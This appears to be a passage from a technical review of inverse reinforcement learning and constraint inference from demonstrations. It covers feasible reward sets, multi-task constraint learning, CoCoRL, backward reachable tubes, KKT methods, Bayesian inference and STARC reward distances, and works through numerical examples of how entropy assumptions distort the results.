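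A new demonstrator strictly shrinks the set of rewards if they would lose more than their bound under some reward in it. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition. If earlier demonstrators visited n state-action pairs and the newcomer spends a share m of their time elsewhere, the set shrinks whenever the newcomer's bound is below m/n. The proof uses a reward spread evenly over the n visited pairs, under which all earlier demonstrators are optimal and the newcomer loses exactly m/n. In a large task, the bound must be very small to meet this condition. With 100 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends 20% of their time elsewhere, it has to be below 0.002.

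### When the intersection recovers the right rewards

Kim and colleagues measure success by the largest amount that truly optimal behaviour d* could lose under any reward left in the set. Their first theorem limits this gap to

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d is any mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, ε is the same mixture of their bounds, and the first term adds up the absolute differences from d*. Under any feasible reward, the mixture loses at most ε, and switching from the mixture to d* changes the return by at most the first term. In the two-action example the theorem gives 0.3, while the true gap is 0.11. This guarantee is useful only if some mixture of demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour.

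The second theorem does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. It takes any bad reward r̃ under which d* loses more than δ, and compares it with a reward r′ under which d* is optimal. The loss of demonstrator k under r̃ splits into three parts:

(loss of d* under r̃) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + (loss of d_k under r′).

The first part exceeds δ, so if the second is positive and the third is within δ of the declared bound ε_k, the total exceeds ε_k and the constraint excludes r̃. If the observer can find such an r′ and k for every bad reward, the gap is at most δ. Kim and colleagues prove that finitely many demonstrators can be enough.

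Demonstrators can cover every right action between them and still fail to meet these conditions. Suppose two situations arise equally often, each with a right and a wrong action. One demonstrator gets only the first situation right, and the other gets only the second right. The true reward gives ½ to each right action, so each demonstrator loses ¼. They would also each lose ¼ under a reward that gives ½ to each wrong action. Any bounds that allow the true reward therefore also allow its opposite. This is consistent with the theorem, whose second condition fails here, but an observer who does not know the true reward cannot easily check that condition.

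### Selecting a reward from the intersection

The constant reward satisfies every bound, so this set needs a selection rule too. Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be much worse. In the example with two situations, all rewards tie under a uniformly random baseline, because the average demonstrator is also uniformly random. With a baseline that is wrong in both situations, the rule selects a reward that favours the right actions. The baseline plays a similar role to the reference in relative entropy, and the result depends on it in a similar way.

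They also propose a margin for state-action pairs that no demonstrator visited. With a margin of δ, a policy that spends a share m of its time on such pairs loses at least δm minus the smallest declared bound, so the margin guarantees a loss only if δm exceeds that bound. A third option is to add comparisons, such as that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a stated amount. Such a comparison is another linear inequality and directly excludes the constant reward.

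### Two constructed failures of other methods

Kim and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy estimator and a ranking-based estimator can both remain very inaccurate even when the first theorem guarantees a tiny gap.

The maximum-entropy case has two actions and one good demonstrator, who nearly always takes the better action and has a small declared bound. Many bad demonstrators always take the worse action and have a bound of 1, which imposes no constraint. The estimator gives each demonstrator a fixed inverse temperature based on their bound. If this is 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.5 for the bad ones, 22 bad demonstrators are enough to make the worse action look better by at least 0.5. If the good demonstrator errs 1% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, the feasible set limits how much better the worse action can look to about 0.01, however many bad demonstrators there are.

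This is a weakness of adding up likelihoods. Learning the temperatures would not fix it, because the likelihood is highest when the majority is modelled as precise and the lone dissenter as random. But the construction depends on giving the bad demonstrators some weight. A bound of 1 means that their behaviour carries no information about the reward. An estimator that used this bound to set their inverse temperature to zero would give them no weight and infer the right preference.

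The ranking case has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two almost always take the second, and one always takes the third. The data show only that each of the first three demonstrators outperforms the last. Two of these three comparisons mostly involve the second action, so the estimator puts all the reward on that action and none on the best one. If the data also included comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two middling ones, the estimator would put all the reward on the best action.

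### Results on a grid and with a language model

The main experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. In the first case, demonstrator k knows k of the portals, so the last demonstrator is optimal. In the second, each demonstrator knows only one portal, so none is close to optimal, but together they know all the portals. Each demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, and Kim and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random maps. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal policy under the recovered reward.

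| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more impressive because the feasible-set method improved almost ninefold without seeing a good demonstrator, while the maximum-entropy estimator hardly improved.

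Two features of the test favour the new method, though. First, the maximum-entropy estimator used an inverse temperature of 1 for every demonstrator, and both methods had to keep the total reward at 1 across 2,000 state-action pairs. A reward spread evenly over one action in each cell would give only 0.0025 per step, far too little to make that model predict consistent behaviour. Normally the reward could grow to compensate for a wrong temperature, but the fixed total prevented this. Second, a constant reward would achieve a perfect loss of 0, so a low loss does not prove that a reward is informative. The selection rule is meant to prevent such rewards, but the loss cannot confirm that it did.

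The other experiment avoids that second problem. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions that require one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They tested whether the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. Trained with the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five, averaging 70.2%. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

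Kim and colleagues attribute the low figure to the poor quality of the pooled data. That would explain a preference for "unknown", which four in five demonstrators write on any given line, but the wrong answers in the test used real tools. On a question with one call and all five demonstrators, one demonstrator uses the correct tool and none uses another real tool, so an exact maximum-entropy solution would rank the correct answer above the wrong ones. How the network generalised probably matters too. The feasible-set method also had extra information from its baseline, which wrote "unknown" on every line and so gave the method examples of mistakes. A maximum-entropy observer could use the same baseline as a reference policy, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. The correct tool, used 20% of the time by the demonstrators and almost never by the baseline, would then get a high reward,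 and "unknown", at 80% against nearly 100%, a slightly negative one.

### When the declared bounds are wrong

All the recovery guarantees assume that the declared bounds allow the rewards the observer is looking for. To see what happens if they don't, suppose the true Δ in the two-action example is 1, so the demonstrator who picks the better action 90% of the time loses 0.1.

| Declared bound | Values of Δ that remain |
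|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only |
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.5 |
| 0.1 (correct) | −0.11 to 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.56 to 1 |
| 0.9 | −1 to 1 |

If the bound is too high, the set still contains the true reward but also more wrong ones, and at 0.9 the record excludes nothing. A bound that is too low excludes the true reward and pushes the set towards indifference. The observer gets no warning of this, because the constant reward always remains and the set is never empty. With a uniformly random baseline, the selection rule still prefers the right action at every bound in the table except 0, so moderate errors in the bound are harmless for this demonstrator.

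A bound that is too tight can do harm when the demonstrator is poor. Suppose another demonstrator picks the better action only 10% of the time, and the observer again declares a bound of 0.1 although this demonstrator really loses 0.9. This record alone allows any Δ from −1 to 0.11, and the selection rule picks −1, the reverse of the truth. If the observer combines both demonstrators, only values between −0.11 and 0.11 remain, and the rule has no reason to prefer any of them. A single tight bound can exclude a reward however well it fits everyone else. This kept the 22 bad demonstrators from overriding the good one, but it also means that one mistaken bound can exclude the correct reward.

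Comparisons between demonstrators can expose such a mistake. If the observer also knows that the first demonstrator outperforms the second by at least 0.2, Δ must be at least 0.25. No reward satisfies both this bound and the upper limit of 0.11, so at least one of the declarations must be wrong.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and how strongly the constraints are violated. They used 0.1 for every demonstrator in both experiments, so the experiments don't show how sensitive the results are to this number. No policy can lose more than the largest single entry of the reward, so on the grid a bound of 0.1 can exclude only rewards that give one state-action pair more than a tenth of the total. Any reward spread more thinly satisfies the bound, whatever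 the demonstrators did, and the baseline determines the choice among such rewards.

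## Inferring constraints by other means

Scobee and Sastry's greedy likelihood method bans permitted paths when the demonstrator is more consistent than the model predicts. Most alternatives avoid predicting how often a demonstrator makes mistakes. Some look for a better path that the demonstrator passed up, and others collect behaviour that demonstrators have shown to be safe. Neither approach needs a temperature, but the reinforcement learning they run as a subroutine often reintroduces an entropy bonus.

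### Adjusting the constraint until the behaviour matches

Suppose again that the puddle doesn't harm the delivery robot, but its owner allows at most one trip in five through it. The observer knows the reward and wants to find the rule. A policy trained on the reward alone drives through the puddle on every trip, more often than the robot did. The observer therefore attaches a cost to entering the puddle and retrains the policy, capping its average cost at the robot's average. The new policy enters the puddle on exactly 20% of trips, so the observer stops there. This observer has found a limit of 20%, whereas the maximum-entropy observer inferred a puddle penalty of 2.69.

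Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues use this kind of iterative adjustment to learn soft constraints in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022). Their method assumes the reward is known and alternates between updating a policy and correcting the constraint. It can handle continuous states and random environments, and they evaluated it on highway driving data and other tasks.

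Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, describe a similar procedure as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. Write J(π,f) for the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E for the demonstrator's policy. In each round, the policy player solves

maximise J(π,r) subject to J(π,c) ≤ J(π_E,c).

The constraint player then chooses, from a given class, the c that maximises the average of

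J(πᵢ,c) − J(π_E,c)

over all the policies πᵢ produced so far, minus a term that keeps its choices stable. In other words, it looks for a cost that the learned policies incur and the demonstrator avoids.

They prove that at least one of the resulting constraints leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and whose true cost exceeds the demonstrator's by an amount that shrinks towards zero over the rounds. The reward guarantee follows directly from the fact that the demonstrator's own policy always satisfies the cap. The safety guarantee requires the true constraint to be in the class. The demonstrator must be safe but need not be optimal. The guarantees do not extend to the constraint itself, because demonstrations cannot distinguish between constraints that differ only in states the demonstrator never visits.

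In the three-path example, the demonstrator always takes A, although B and C are also permitted. A policy player that simply maximises reward also takes A every time, so the constraint player gains nothing by forbidding B or C. With an entropy bonus at α = 1, the policy takes B or C on 42% of trips, so the constraint player gains by forbidding both. More generally, Kim, Swamy and colleagues point out that an entropy-regularised policy can reach every state, which gives the constraint player an incentive to forbid every state the demonstrator did not visit.

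### Several tasks under one rule

Their remedy is to use demonstrations of several tasks carried out under the same constraint. The constraint player can then compare all the learned policies with all the demonstrations at once, which makes it less attractive to forbid a state that a demonstrator passes through in any of the tasks. The observer has to know the reward for each task.

Identifying the constraint exactly would take many tasks. With S states and A actions, Kim, Swamy and colleagues require SA different optimal policies. The constraint must prevent each policy from earning a higher reward, and no policy may be a mixture of the others. A grid with 36 cells and four actions would need 144 such policies. They consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, policies trained under the learned constraint do nearly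 as well as the demonstrators, on average, in both reward and safety on new tasks from that distribution. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of tasks needed.

They first tested the single-task game on a simulated four-legged robot with either a speed limit or a line it was not supposed to cross. The learned constraint could only be a linear function of the robot's speed or position, and it converged to the true constraint. When they added noise to the demonstrator's actions, the learned constraint no longer matched the true one exactly, but the resulting policy was as safe as the demonstrator and earned more reward.

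In a maze with ten start-and-goal combinations, the robot could pass through walls but was penalised for it. A constraint learned from one task included false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and combining the ten did not work either. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. This comparison changed the data but not the entropy bonus, so it doesn't show how many of the false walls the bonus caused.

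### Safe mixtures when the rewards are unknown

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, a method that infers constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of known features and that every demonstrator respects the same limits. If two demonstrators' feature expectations, f₁ and f₂, both satisfy a limit w·f ≤ b, then so does any weighted average of them. The observer can therefore treat as safe the convex hull of the demonstrated feature expectations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Standard geometry converts the hull into linear constraints, and an agent can then optimise a new reward within them.

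For example, suppose one driver averages two minutes of speeding per trip and never follows other cars too closely, while another follows too closely for two minutes but never speeds. A driver who does one minute of each must be within the rules. Two minutes of each might break a limit on the combined total, so CoCoRL excludes it. It also excludes a driver who does neither, unless the demonstrations include one, because it doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer.

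CoCoRL doesn't model how the demonstrators behave, so its safety guarantee holds even if they are careless or biased, as long as their demonstrations are safe. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the hull is the largest set with this guarantee, because for any behaviour outside it, some constraint fits all the demonstrations and forbids that behaviour. CoCoRL therefore keeps only the behaviour that every fitting constraint permits, whereas a feasible reward set includes every reward that fits the demonstrations.

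Random choice affects only how quickly the hull grows to include the best safe behaviour. The guarantee on this speed assumes that the demonstrators' rewards come from the same distribution as the new ones. If the true safe set has ten corners and the observer accepts a 5% chance of missing the best safe policy, the guarantee requires about 1,060 demonstrators when all of them are optimal. An alternative version assumes that demonstrators choose whole policies with probability proportional to exp(β × return). With β = 1, two features and γ = 0.9, it requires about 2.6 billion demonstrators. This number increases with β, even though more consistent demonstrators should reveal the corners faster, so the bound is far too loose to predict how many demonstrators are needed.

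In ten-by-ten grids with limits on visits to certain cells, CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies. Three methods based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning did not, even though one was given the demonstrators' rewards and only had to learn a shared penalty. Choosing the best demonstrated policy worked as well as CoCoRL in the original grid, but was unsafe once the dynamics changed.

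The researchers then simulated a road intersection, where CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right and had to drive straight on. It remained safe and earned high returns after about 200 demonstrations. When the safe set was small, its optimiser sometimes found no policy in that set, and the car stopped before the intersection. Cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances.

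Kim, Swamy and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of past behaviour may do very badly on a new task. The objection is strongest when the features distinguish every state and action, because the learner can then only replay what it has seen. Coarser features give the learner more freedom, but they must still capture everything the constraints depend on.

### States from which failure is unavoidable

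A car travelling at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. Careful drivers therefore never head towards a wall at that speed when it is 8 metres away, because they could not stop in time. An observer who sees only careful drivers cannot tell whether the rule forbids only hitting the wall or also forbids heading towards it at that speed from 8 metres away.

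Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove this in general in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*. In control engineering, the failure set is the set of states where something has already gone wrong. The backward reachable tube contains these states and all those from which failure is unavoidable. A demonstrator who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, so replacing one with the other leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The tube's definition assumes the worst possible disturbances, such as wind. A demonstrator who meets milder ones could sometimes pass through the tube safely, and the argument would then not hold exactly.

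They go on to prove that constraint inference recovers exactly the tube under ideal conditions, and this proof depends on entropy. At the start, nothing is forbidden. The best way to distinguish the learned policy's states from the demonstrator's is to give each state the score

c(s) = log(how often the policy visits s / how often the demonstrator visits s).

The entropy bonus makes the policy visit every state and the demonstrator visit every state outside the tube, so the score is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. If a less random demonstrator never visits some safe states, the score is infinite there too, which again produces false constraints. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that complete coverage is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest combining many tasks.

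They tested this with the multi-task game, using a simulated car, a round obstacle and about 200 start-goal pairs. The learned region resembled the tube they had computed separately, and it was larger for a car with weaker controls. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations covered poorly.

A learned ban on states just in front of the obstacle will therefore look false if the observer compares it with the obstacle alone, even though entering those states would have led to a crash. Learned constraints also transfer poorly to more agile systems. A constraint learned from the car that needs 10 metres to stop would keep a car with brakes twice as strong 10 metres away, when 5 would be enough. A very agile demonstrator causes less of a problem, because it reveals something close to the failure set itself. Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, learning constraints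 from systems with different dynamics and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids.

### Reading a constraint from optimality conditions

Methods from control theory infer constraints from the demonstrated trajectory itself. Suppose a robot is trying to minimise (x − 5)², where x is its position, and stops at x = 3. The slope there is −4, so moving right would reduce the value further. Stopping at 3 is optimal only if a constraint there offsets the slope with a strength of 4. If the robot had stopped at 5, the slope would be zero and there would be no evidence of a constraint.

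The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions extend this reasoning to whole trajectories. At a constrained optimum, the gradient of the cost and the gradients of the constraints, each weighted by a multiplier λ ≥ 0, must sum to zero. A multiplier can be positive only where its constraint is binding, meaning the trajectory is at the limit. An observer who knows the cost and the dynamics can search for the constraint that makes these conditions hold.

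Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, do this for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and straight-line boundaries. If the observer knows how many constraints there are and when each one is binding, they can recover each boundary exactly from enough independent states on it. Otherwise, the algorithm minimises the KKT residual, which is the total squared violation of the KKT conditions. It alternates between estimating the multipliers and estimating the boundary, both by ordinary least squares. It always converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. It adds constraints one at a time until the residual stops falling noticeably.

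Deciding when to stop the inference plays the same role as the temperature in a likelihood. A careless robot that stops at 4.9 with no wall in the way leaves a squared residual of 0.04, compared with 16 for the robot that stops at 3. The observer has to attribute 0.04 to a mistake and 16 to a wall. Expressing the cost in units ten times smaller multiplies both squared residuals by 100, so a fixed threshold can give different answers in different units.

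In a two-dimensional simulation with ten demonstrations, the method recognised much more of the safe region than an earlier KKT-based method, and mislabelled a similar amount of unsafe space as safe. With a single noisy demonstration, it sometimes got a boundary wrong. It also worked on a simulated robot arm whose actual movements deviated from the planned optimum. The trajectories started close together and were chosen to touch the constraints. Papadimitriou and Li note that inference can be inaccurate when demonstrations do not interact with the constraints.

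### Better trajectories that the demonstrator did not take

The KKT conditions describe only where the demonstrator went. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) adds evidence about places the demonstrator did not go. Its method, CF-KKT, requires the reward and its gradient, but it learns the dynamics from the demonstrations and represents the constraint with a neural network.

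The KKT part of the training penalises violations of the KKT conditions along the demonstrations. Zhang, Chou and Chiu apply the conditions to one step at a time because the full version, which links the steps, made training unstable. This penalty therefore only approximates the full conditions.

For the other part, the algorithm takes 24-step pieces of a demonstration and generates 64 randomly altered versions of each. It predicts where each version leads using the learned dynamics, so no robot has to carry it out. It then adds the predicted reward to an estimate of the reward the demonstrator could still get afterwards. If an altered version scores higher than the demonstrator's own actions, the network learns to mark it as forbidden.

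CF-KKT uses reasoning similar to Scobee and Sastry's, but only strictly better alternatives count as evidence of a constraint. In the three-path example, it would not infer constraints on B or C, because both are worse than A. Its constraint learner has no temperature or entropy bonus, and the method works without difficulty when the demonstrator is very consistent.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu's method can infer false constraints when the demonstrator is not globally optimal. They prove that a trajectory better than the demonstration must violate a constraint, but the proof assumes that the demonstrator is globally optimal and that the learned dynamics and values are exact. The method is meant for locally optimal demonstrators, who cannot improve by making small changes but may have missed a better route elsewhere. If someone walks around the long side of a lake out of habit, a generated trajectory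 around the short side has a higher reward, and the algorithm treats it as forbidden. Keeping generated trajectories near the demonstration reduces this risk, but the changes are not always small. In the main robot experiments, the random noise was so strong relative to the permitted range that more than 60% of the altered controls hit a limit.

When the researchers checked this assumption against the true constraints, 92% to 100% of the trajectories that the algorithm selected contained a violation. This supports the assumption for these simulated demonstrators, but does not show that it holds for people who settle for slightly less than the best. The rule accepts any predicted improvement, however small, so a slightly suboptimal choice can look like obedience to a constraint.

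The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an existing method that learns from recorded data but also needs trajectories that may break the constraint. Each method learned a constraint, which then determined what recorded data a new policy could learn from. The table gives the average number of violations in 1,000 steps over ten training runs.

| Simulated robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|
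| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Violations fell on every task, by 35% to 97%. The half-cheetah result is the weakest, because the difference is small relative to the variation between runs. Average reward rose on the ant with limited joint speeds and on the hopper, but fell on the other tasks. CF-KKT learned its constraints from safe data alone, but the final policies were also trained on the possibly unsafe recordings.

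In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE, where 1 is a perfect match. When the form of the constraint was known except for one number, a separate KKT-based method recovered that number well from a single trajectory on three of four robots. On the fourth, it estimated a boundary at −2.05 instead of −3.

Neither part of CF-KKT works well alone. The network classified everything as forbidden when trained with only the generated trajectories, and allowed too much on four of the five robots when trained with only the KKT conditions. An accurate reward matters too. When a neural network estimated the reward, half-cheetah violations rose to 133.5. They fell back to 51.1 when that network was also trained to match the true reward's gradient, but an observer who doesn't know the reward wouldn't have that gradient.

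### Reporting uncertainty over constraints

Bayesian methods still model choices as random, but they estimate how probable each constraint is. An earlier method by Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown estimates the full posterior distribution over constraints, which Papadimitriou and Li describe as a way to quantify uncertainty. An observer could then ask for more demonstrations where they would reduce that uncertainty the most.

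In the three-path example, suppose the observer starts out thinking that B and C each have an independent 50% chance of being banned, then sees ten trips on A. These are the resulting probabilities that B is banned:

| Assumed temperature | Probability that B is banned |
|---|---|
| α = 1 | 96% |
| α = 0.2 | 52% |
| Either, equally likely beforehand | 62% |

At α = 1, the observer is almost certain of a ban that does not exist. The calculation includes uncertainty about the constraints but treats the temperature as known. After a single trip at α = 1, the probability of a ban would be only 57%, so the posterior does reflect how short the record is, but it doesn't reflect the chance that the temperature is wrong. Allowing for both temperatures greatly reduces the false confidence, because the ten identical trips are then also evidence for the lower one.

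Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, apply the random-choice model to a person who ranks demonstrations instead of to the demonstrator. The person sorts trajectories into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. For a trajectory i from a better group than trajectory j, the model gives the observed ranking a probability of

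exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) / (exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βr̄ⱼ)),

where r̄ is the average reward per step, including penalties for broken constraints, and β controls how consistently the person ranks. The margin m makes the model demand a larger gap in reward. With m = 2, even a gap of 2 in βr̄ gives a probability of only 50%, so fitting pushes the two groups further apart.

Because the formula compares only recorded trajectories, the observer doesn't have to compute Z or train a policy during the search. At each step, the algorithm switches a possible constraint on or off or changes its penalty, then accepts the change with a probability that depends on how well the result explains the rankings. This kind of sampling can estimate a whole posterior, but Papadimitriou and Brown return only the most probable set of constraints and penalties. They report more accurate estimates than existing methods, particularly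 when some violations are much worse than others.

The observer needs to know the ordinary part of the reward and roughly how the margins between groups compare. The sizes of the penalties therefore depend partly on β and on those margins. The demonstrations in the experiments came from soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus. This bonus affects which trajectories the person compares, but not the model used to interpret the rankings.

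### A penalty in place of a constraint

Training policies under a constraint is slow and often unstable. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth proposed a simpler approach in 2024, which Liu and colleagues discuss in their survey. They use ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to learn a corrected reward

r̄(s,a) = r(s,a) − λc(s,a),

where λ is the weight on the cost, and then train an agent to maximise it. In the game between policy and constraint, the observer searches over both c and λ. If the class of costs includes every positive multiple of each cost, λc is just another member of the class. The two searches become one, and the policy player no longer has a separate constraint to satisfy.

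The corrected reward can reproduce the behaviour in the original task but fail when the rewards change. In Liu and colleagues' shortest-path example, a penalty of 1.5 stopped working once the permitted path's value fell by 1, while a ban still worked. A larger penalty also fails if the change is large enough. With a penalty of 1 + η, the agent takes the forbidden path, worth 10, when the permitted one is worth less than 9 − η. The observer could try to turn the penalty back into a constraint, but separating c from λ means solving the constrained problem that this approach was supposed to avoid.

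Soft constraints cause problems even without a ban. The robot that may use the puddle on one trip in five saves 2 each time it does. A perfectly optimal agent that has a penalty instead of this rule will mix the routes as the robot does only if the penalty is exactly 2. The agent is then indifferent between the routes, so driving through the puddle every time is equally optimal. If the detours become longer and the puddle route saves 5, the robot still uses it on one trip in five, but the penalty would have to be 5, so no single penalty fits both tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that both problems can arise in general. The multi-task game avoids the second problem by learning a single cost c and giving it a different weight λ in each task.

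Entropy can hide this failure. At α = 1, the puddle penalty of 2.69 makes a soft-optimal agent use the puddle on 20% of trips, exactly as the rule allows. When the saving rises to 5, the same agent uses the puddle on 83% of trips. Lindner and colleagues saw a similar effect in their simulated intersection: the penalties learned by inverse reinforcement learning led to many more violations after the reward changed. They suggest that the penalties were no longer the right size.

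Whether a penalty or a ban is the right representation depends on the demonstrator. If the puddle does a fixed amount of damage to the robot, the robot should accept that damage when enough is at stake, so a ban would be wrong. Liu and colleagues also argue that a ban, unlike a penalty, applies whatever the dynamics are. This is true of the rule a demonstrator follows, but not always of the ban an observer learns. Qadri and colleagues show that the learned ban can also cover states in which that demonstrator could no longer have avoided failure, and a more agile agent may be able to cross those states safely.

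## Testing a result for distortion by entropy

An observer can rarely check an inferred reward or constraint against the demonstrator's real preferences or rules, because these are unknown. They can still test how much the result depends on the entropy assumption. The five steps below begin with simulation and refitting, which need no new demonstrations, and end with training an agent in a changed environment. Several steps compare two rewards, and subtracting one from the other is a poor measure of how much they differ.

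### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The robot goes left to x or right to y and then stays there, with γ = 0.9. If its true reward is 1 per step in y and 0 elsewhere, an inferred reward of 100 per step in y leads to the same choices, whereas one of −0.1 per step in y leads to the opposite choice even though it is numerically much closer to the true reward.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that avoid this problem. The calculation has three stages:

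1. Remove potential shaping. Pick any fixed policy π, such as a uniformly random one, and replace the reward with c(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s), where V is the ordinary value of π under that reward. This is the advantage of each action over π, which shaping does not change.
2. Normalise. Divide c by its overall size (the square root of its summed squares), so that scale no longer matters.
3. Compare. Take the distance between the two normalised results. Halving it gives the scale from 0 to 1 that Skalse and Abate used for their misspecification results.

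Under the true reward and the random policy, y has a value of 10, x has a value of 0 and the starting state has a value of 4.5. Going right therefore has an advantage of 0.9 × 10 − 4.5 = 4.5, and going left has an advantage of −4.5. If the observer instead infers a single reward of 9 for going right and no reward for being in y, the starting state still has a value of 4.5 and the advantages are still 4.5 and −4.5, so the distance is 0.

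| Inferred reward | Raw distance from the truth | STARC distance | STARC distance with x and y swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per step in y | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 once for going right | 9.06 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 per step in y | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

The reward with the smallest raw distance is the only one that sends the robot the wrong way in the original layout. The last column differs because the distance depends on the dynamics. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing it with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be applied.

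They prove that the distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. If the inferred reward ranks one policy above another, switching to the higher-ranked policy loses at most U times the distance, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward. At least one such switch loses L times the distance or more. The constants U and L depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.2 does not mean a loss of 20%.

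Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, two older measures.

Sampling noise can distort the estimated distance between rewards in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale up to 2, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for the negative of the reward was 1.71, and the ordering of all the tested rewards was still correct. An observer who has to estimate the distance should therefore include a shaped copy as a control. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) uses such copies to compare distance measures when the sample covers few of the possible transitions.

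The choice of distance also affects how reassuring a theorem is. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small adversarial biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, it proves that the reward error is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate object that this bound uses the raw distance, under which a small error can still reverse the ranking of policies.

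### Step 1: simulate three demonstrators

An analyst can choose a plausible reward and compute how an optimal, a Boltzmann-rational and a soft-optimal demonstrator would act on it. The analyst then runs the same inference on all three and measures the errors. The soft-optimal demonstrator is the control. It fits the model, so any error in its inferred reward comes from something other than model mismatch, such as too little data or a failed optimisation. It helps to run the inference once with exact action probabilities and once with a realistic number of trips.

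In the earlier example, an open area with four duplicate actions is truly better than a corridor by 1 per step, and the observer assumes α = 1. The model's log-odds for the open area are 9 × (inferred advantage + log 4). Solving for the advantage gives these results, where the last column adds 1 to each count:

| Demonstrator | Inferred advantage, exact probabilities | Inferred advantage, 100 trips |
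|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 1 | −0.87 |
| Boltzmann-rational | −0.39 | −0.87 |
| Optimal | unlimited | −0.87 |

All three demonstrators almost certainly choose the open area on every one of the 100 trips, so their records are identical. Even the demonstrator who fits the model then appears to prefer the corridor. The smoothed counts would give the right answer only after about two billion trips. Without the control, an observer might have blamed the whole error on misspecification.

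Similar errors for all three demonstrators suggest that the choice among these models matters little for the task. A large difference shows that the choice matters, but doesn't show which model the real demonstrator follows. The observer should also add some of the biased demonstrators that Chan and colleagues simulated, such as a short-sighted one, and repeat the test with several rewards. A wrong model can infer a single reward correctly by luck, as the maximum-entropy observer did in one of the simulations by Bobu and colleagues.

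### Step 2: refit over a range of temperatures

The next step is to refit the real data at several temperatures, for instance from α = 0.1 to α = 10, and compare the learned rewards with each other using the STARC distance. This doesn't require the true reward, because the distance can be computed between any two rewards.

If the whole reward is free to adjust, the refits should differ only in scale. Villin and colleagues add that the rescaled reward must stay within any limit the method places on its size. A distance clearly above 0 points to a prior, a size limit, a hand-set part of the reward or an optimisation failure. In the first three cases, the result depends on a temperature that the observer probably never measured.

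A distance of 0 is only weak evidence that entropy has not distorted the result. In the open-area example, the observer wrongly prefers the corridor at every temperature, by 0.39α per step, even when it has the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's exact probabilities.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on a Bayesian method that assumes Boltzmann rationality. They simulated demonstrators at four temperatures, from random to optimal, and fitted the model to each demonstrator four times, assuming a different one of these temperatures each time. Over 30 repetitions, they measured how much probability the fitted model gave to the best action in held-out data. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a higher temperature than the true one. Overall, a slight overestimate of the temperature seemed safer than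 an underestimate. This result is about predicting actions and would be a bad guide for constraint inference, where too high a temperature causes false bans that more data can reinforce.

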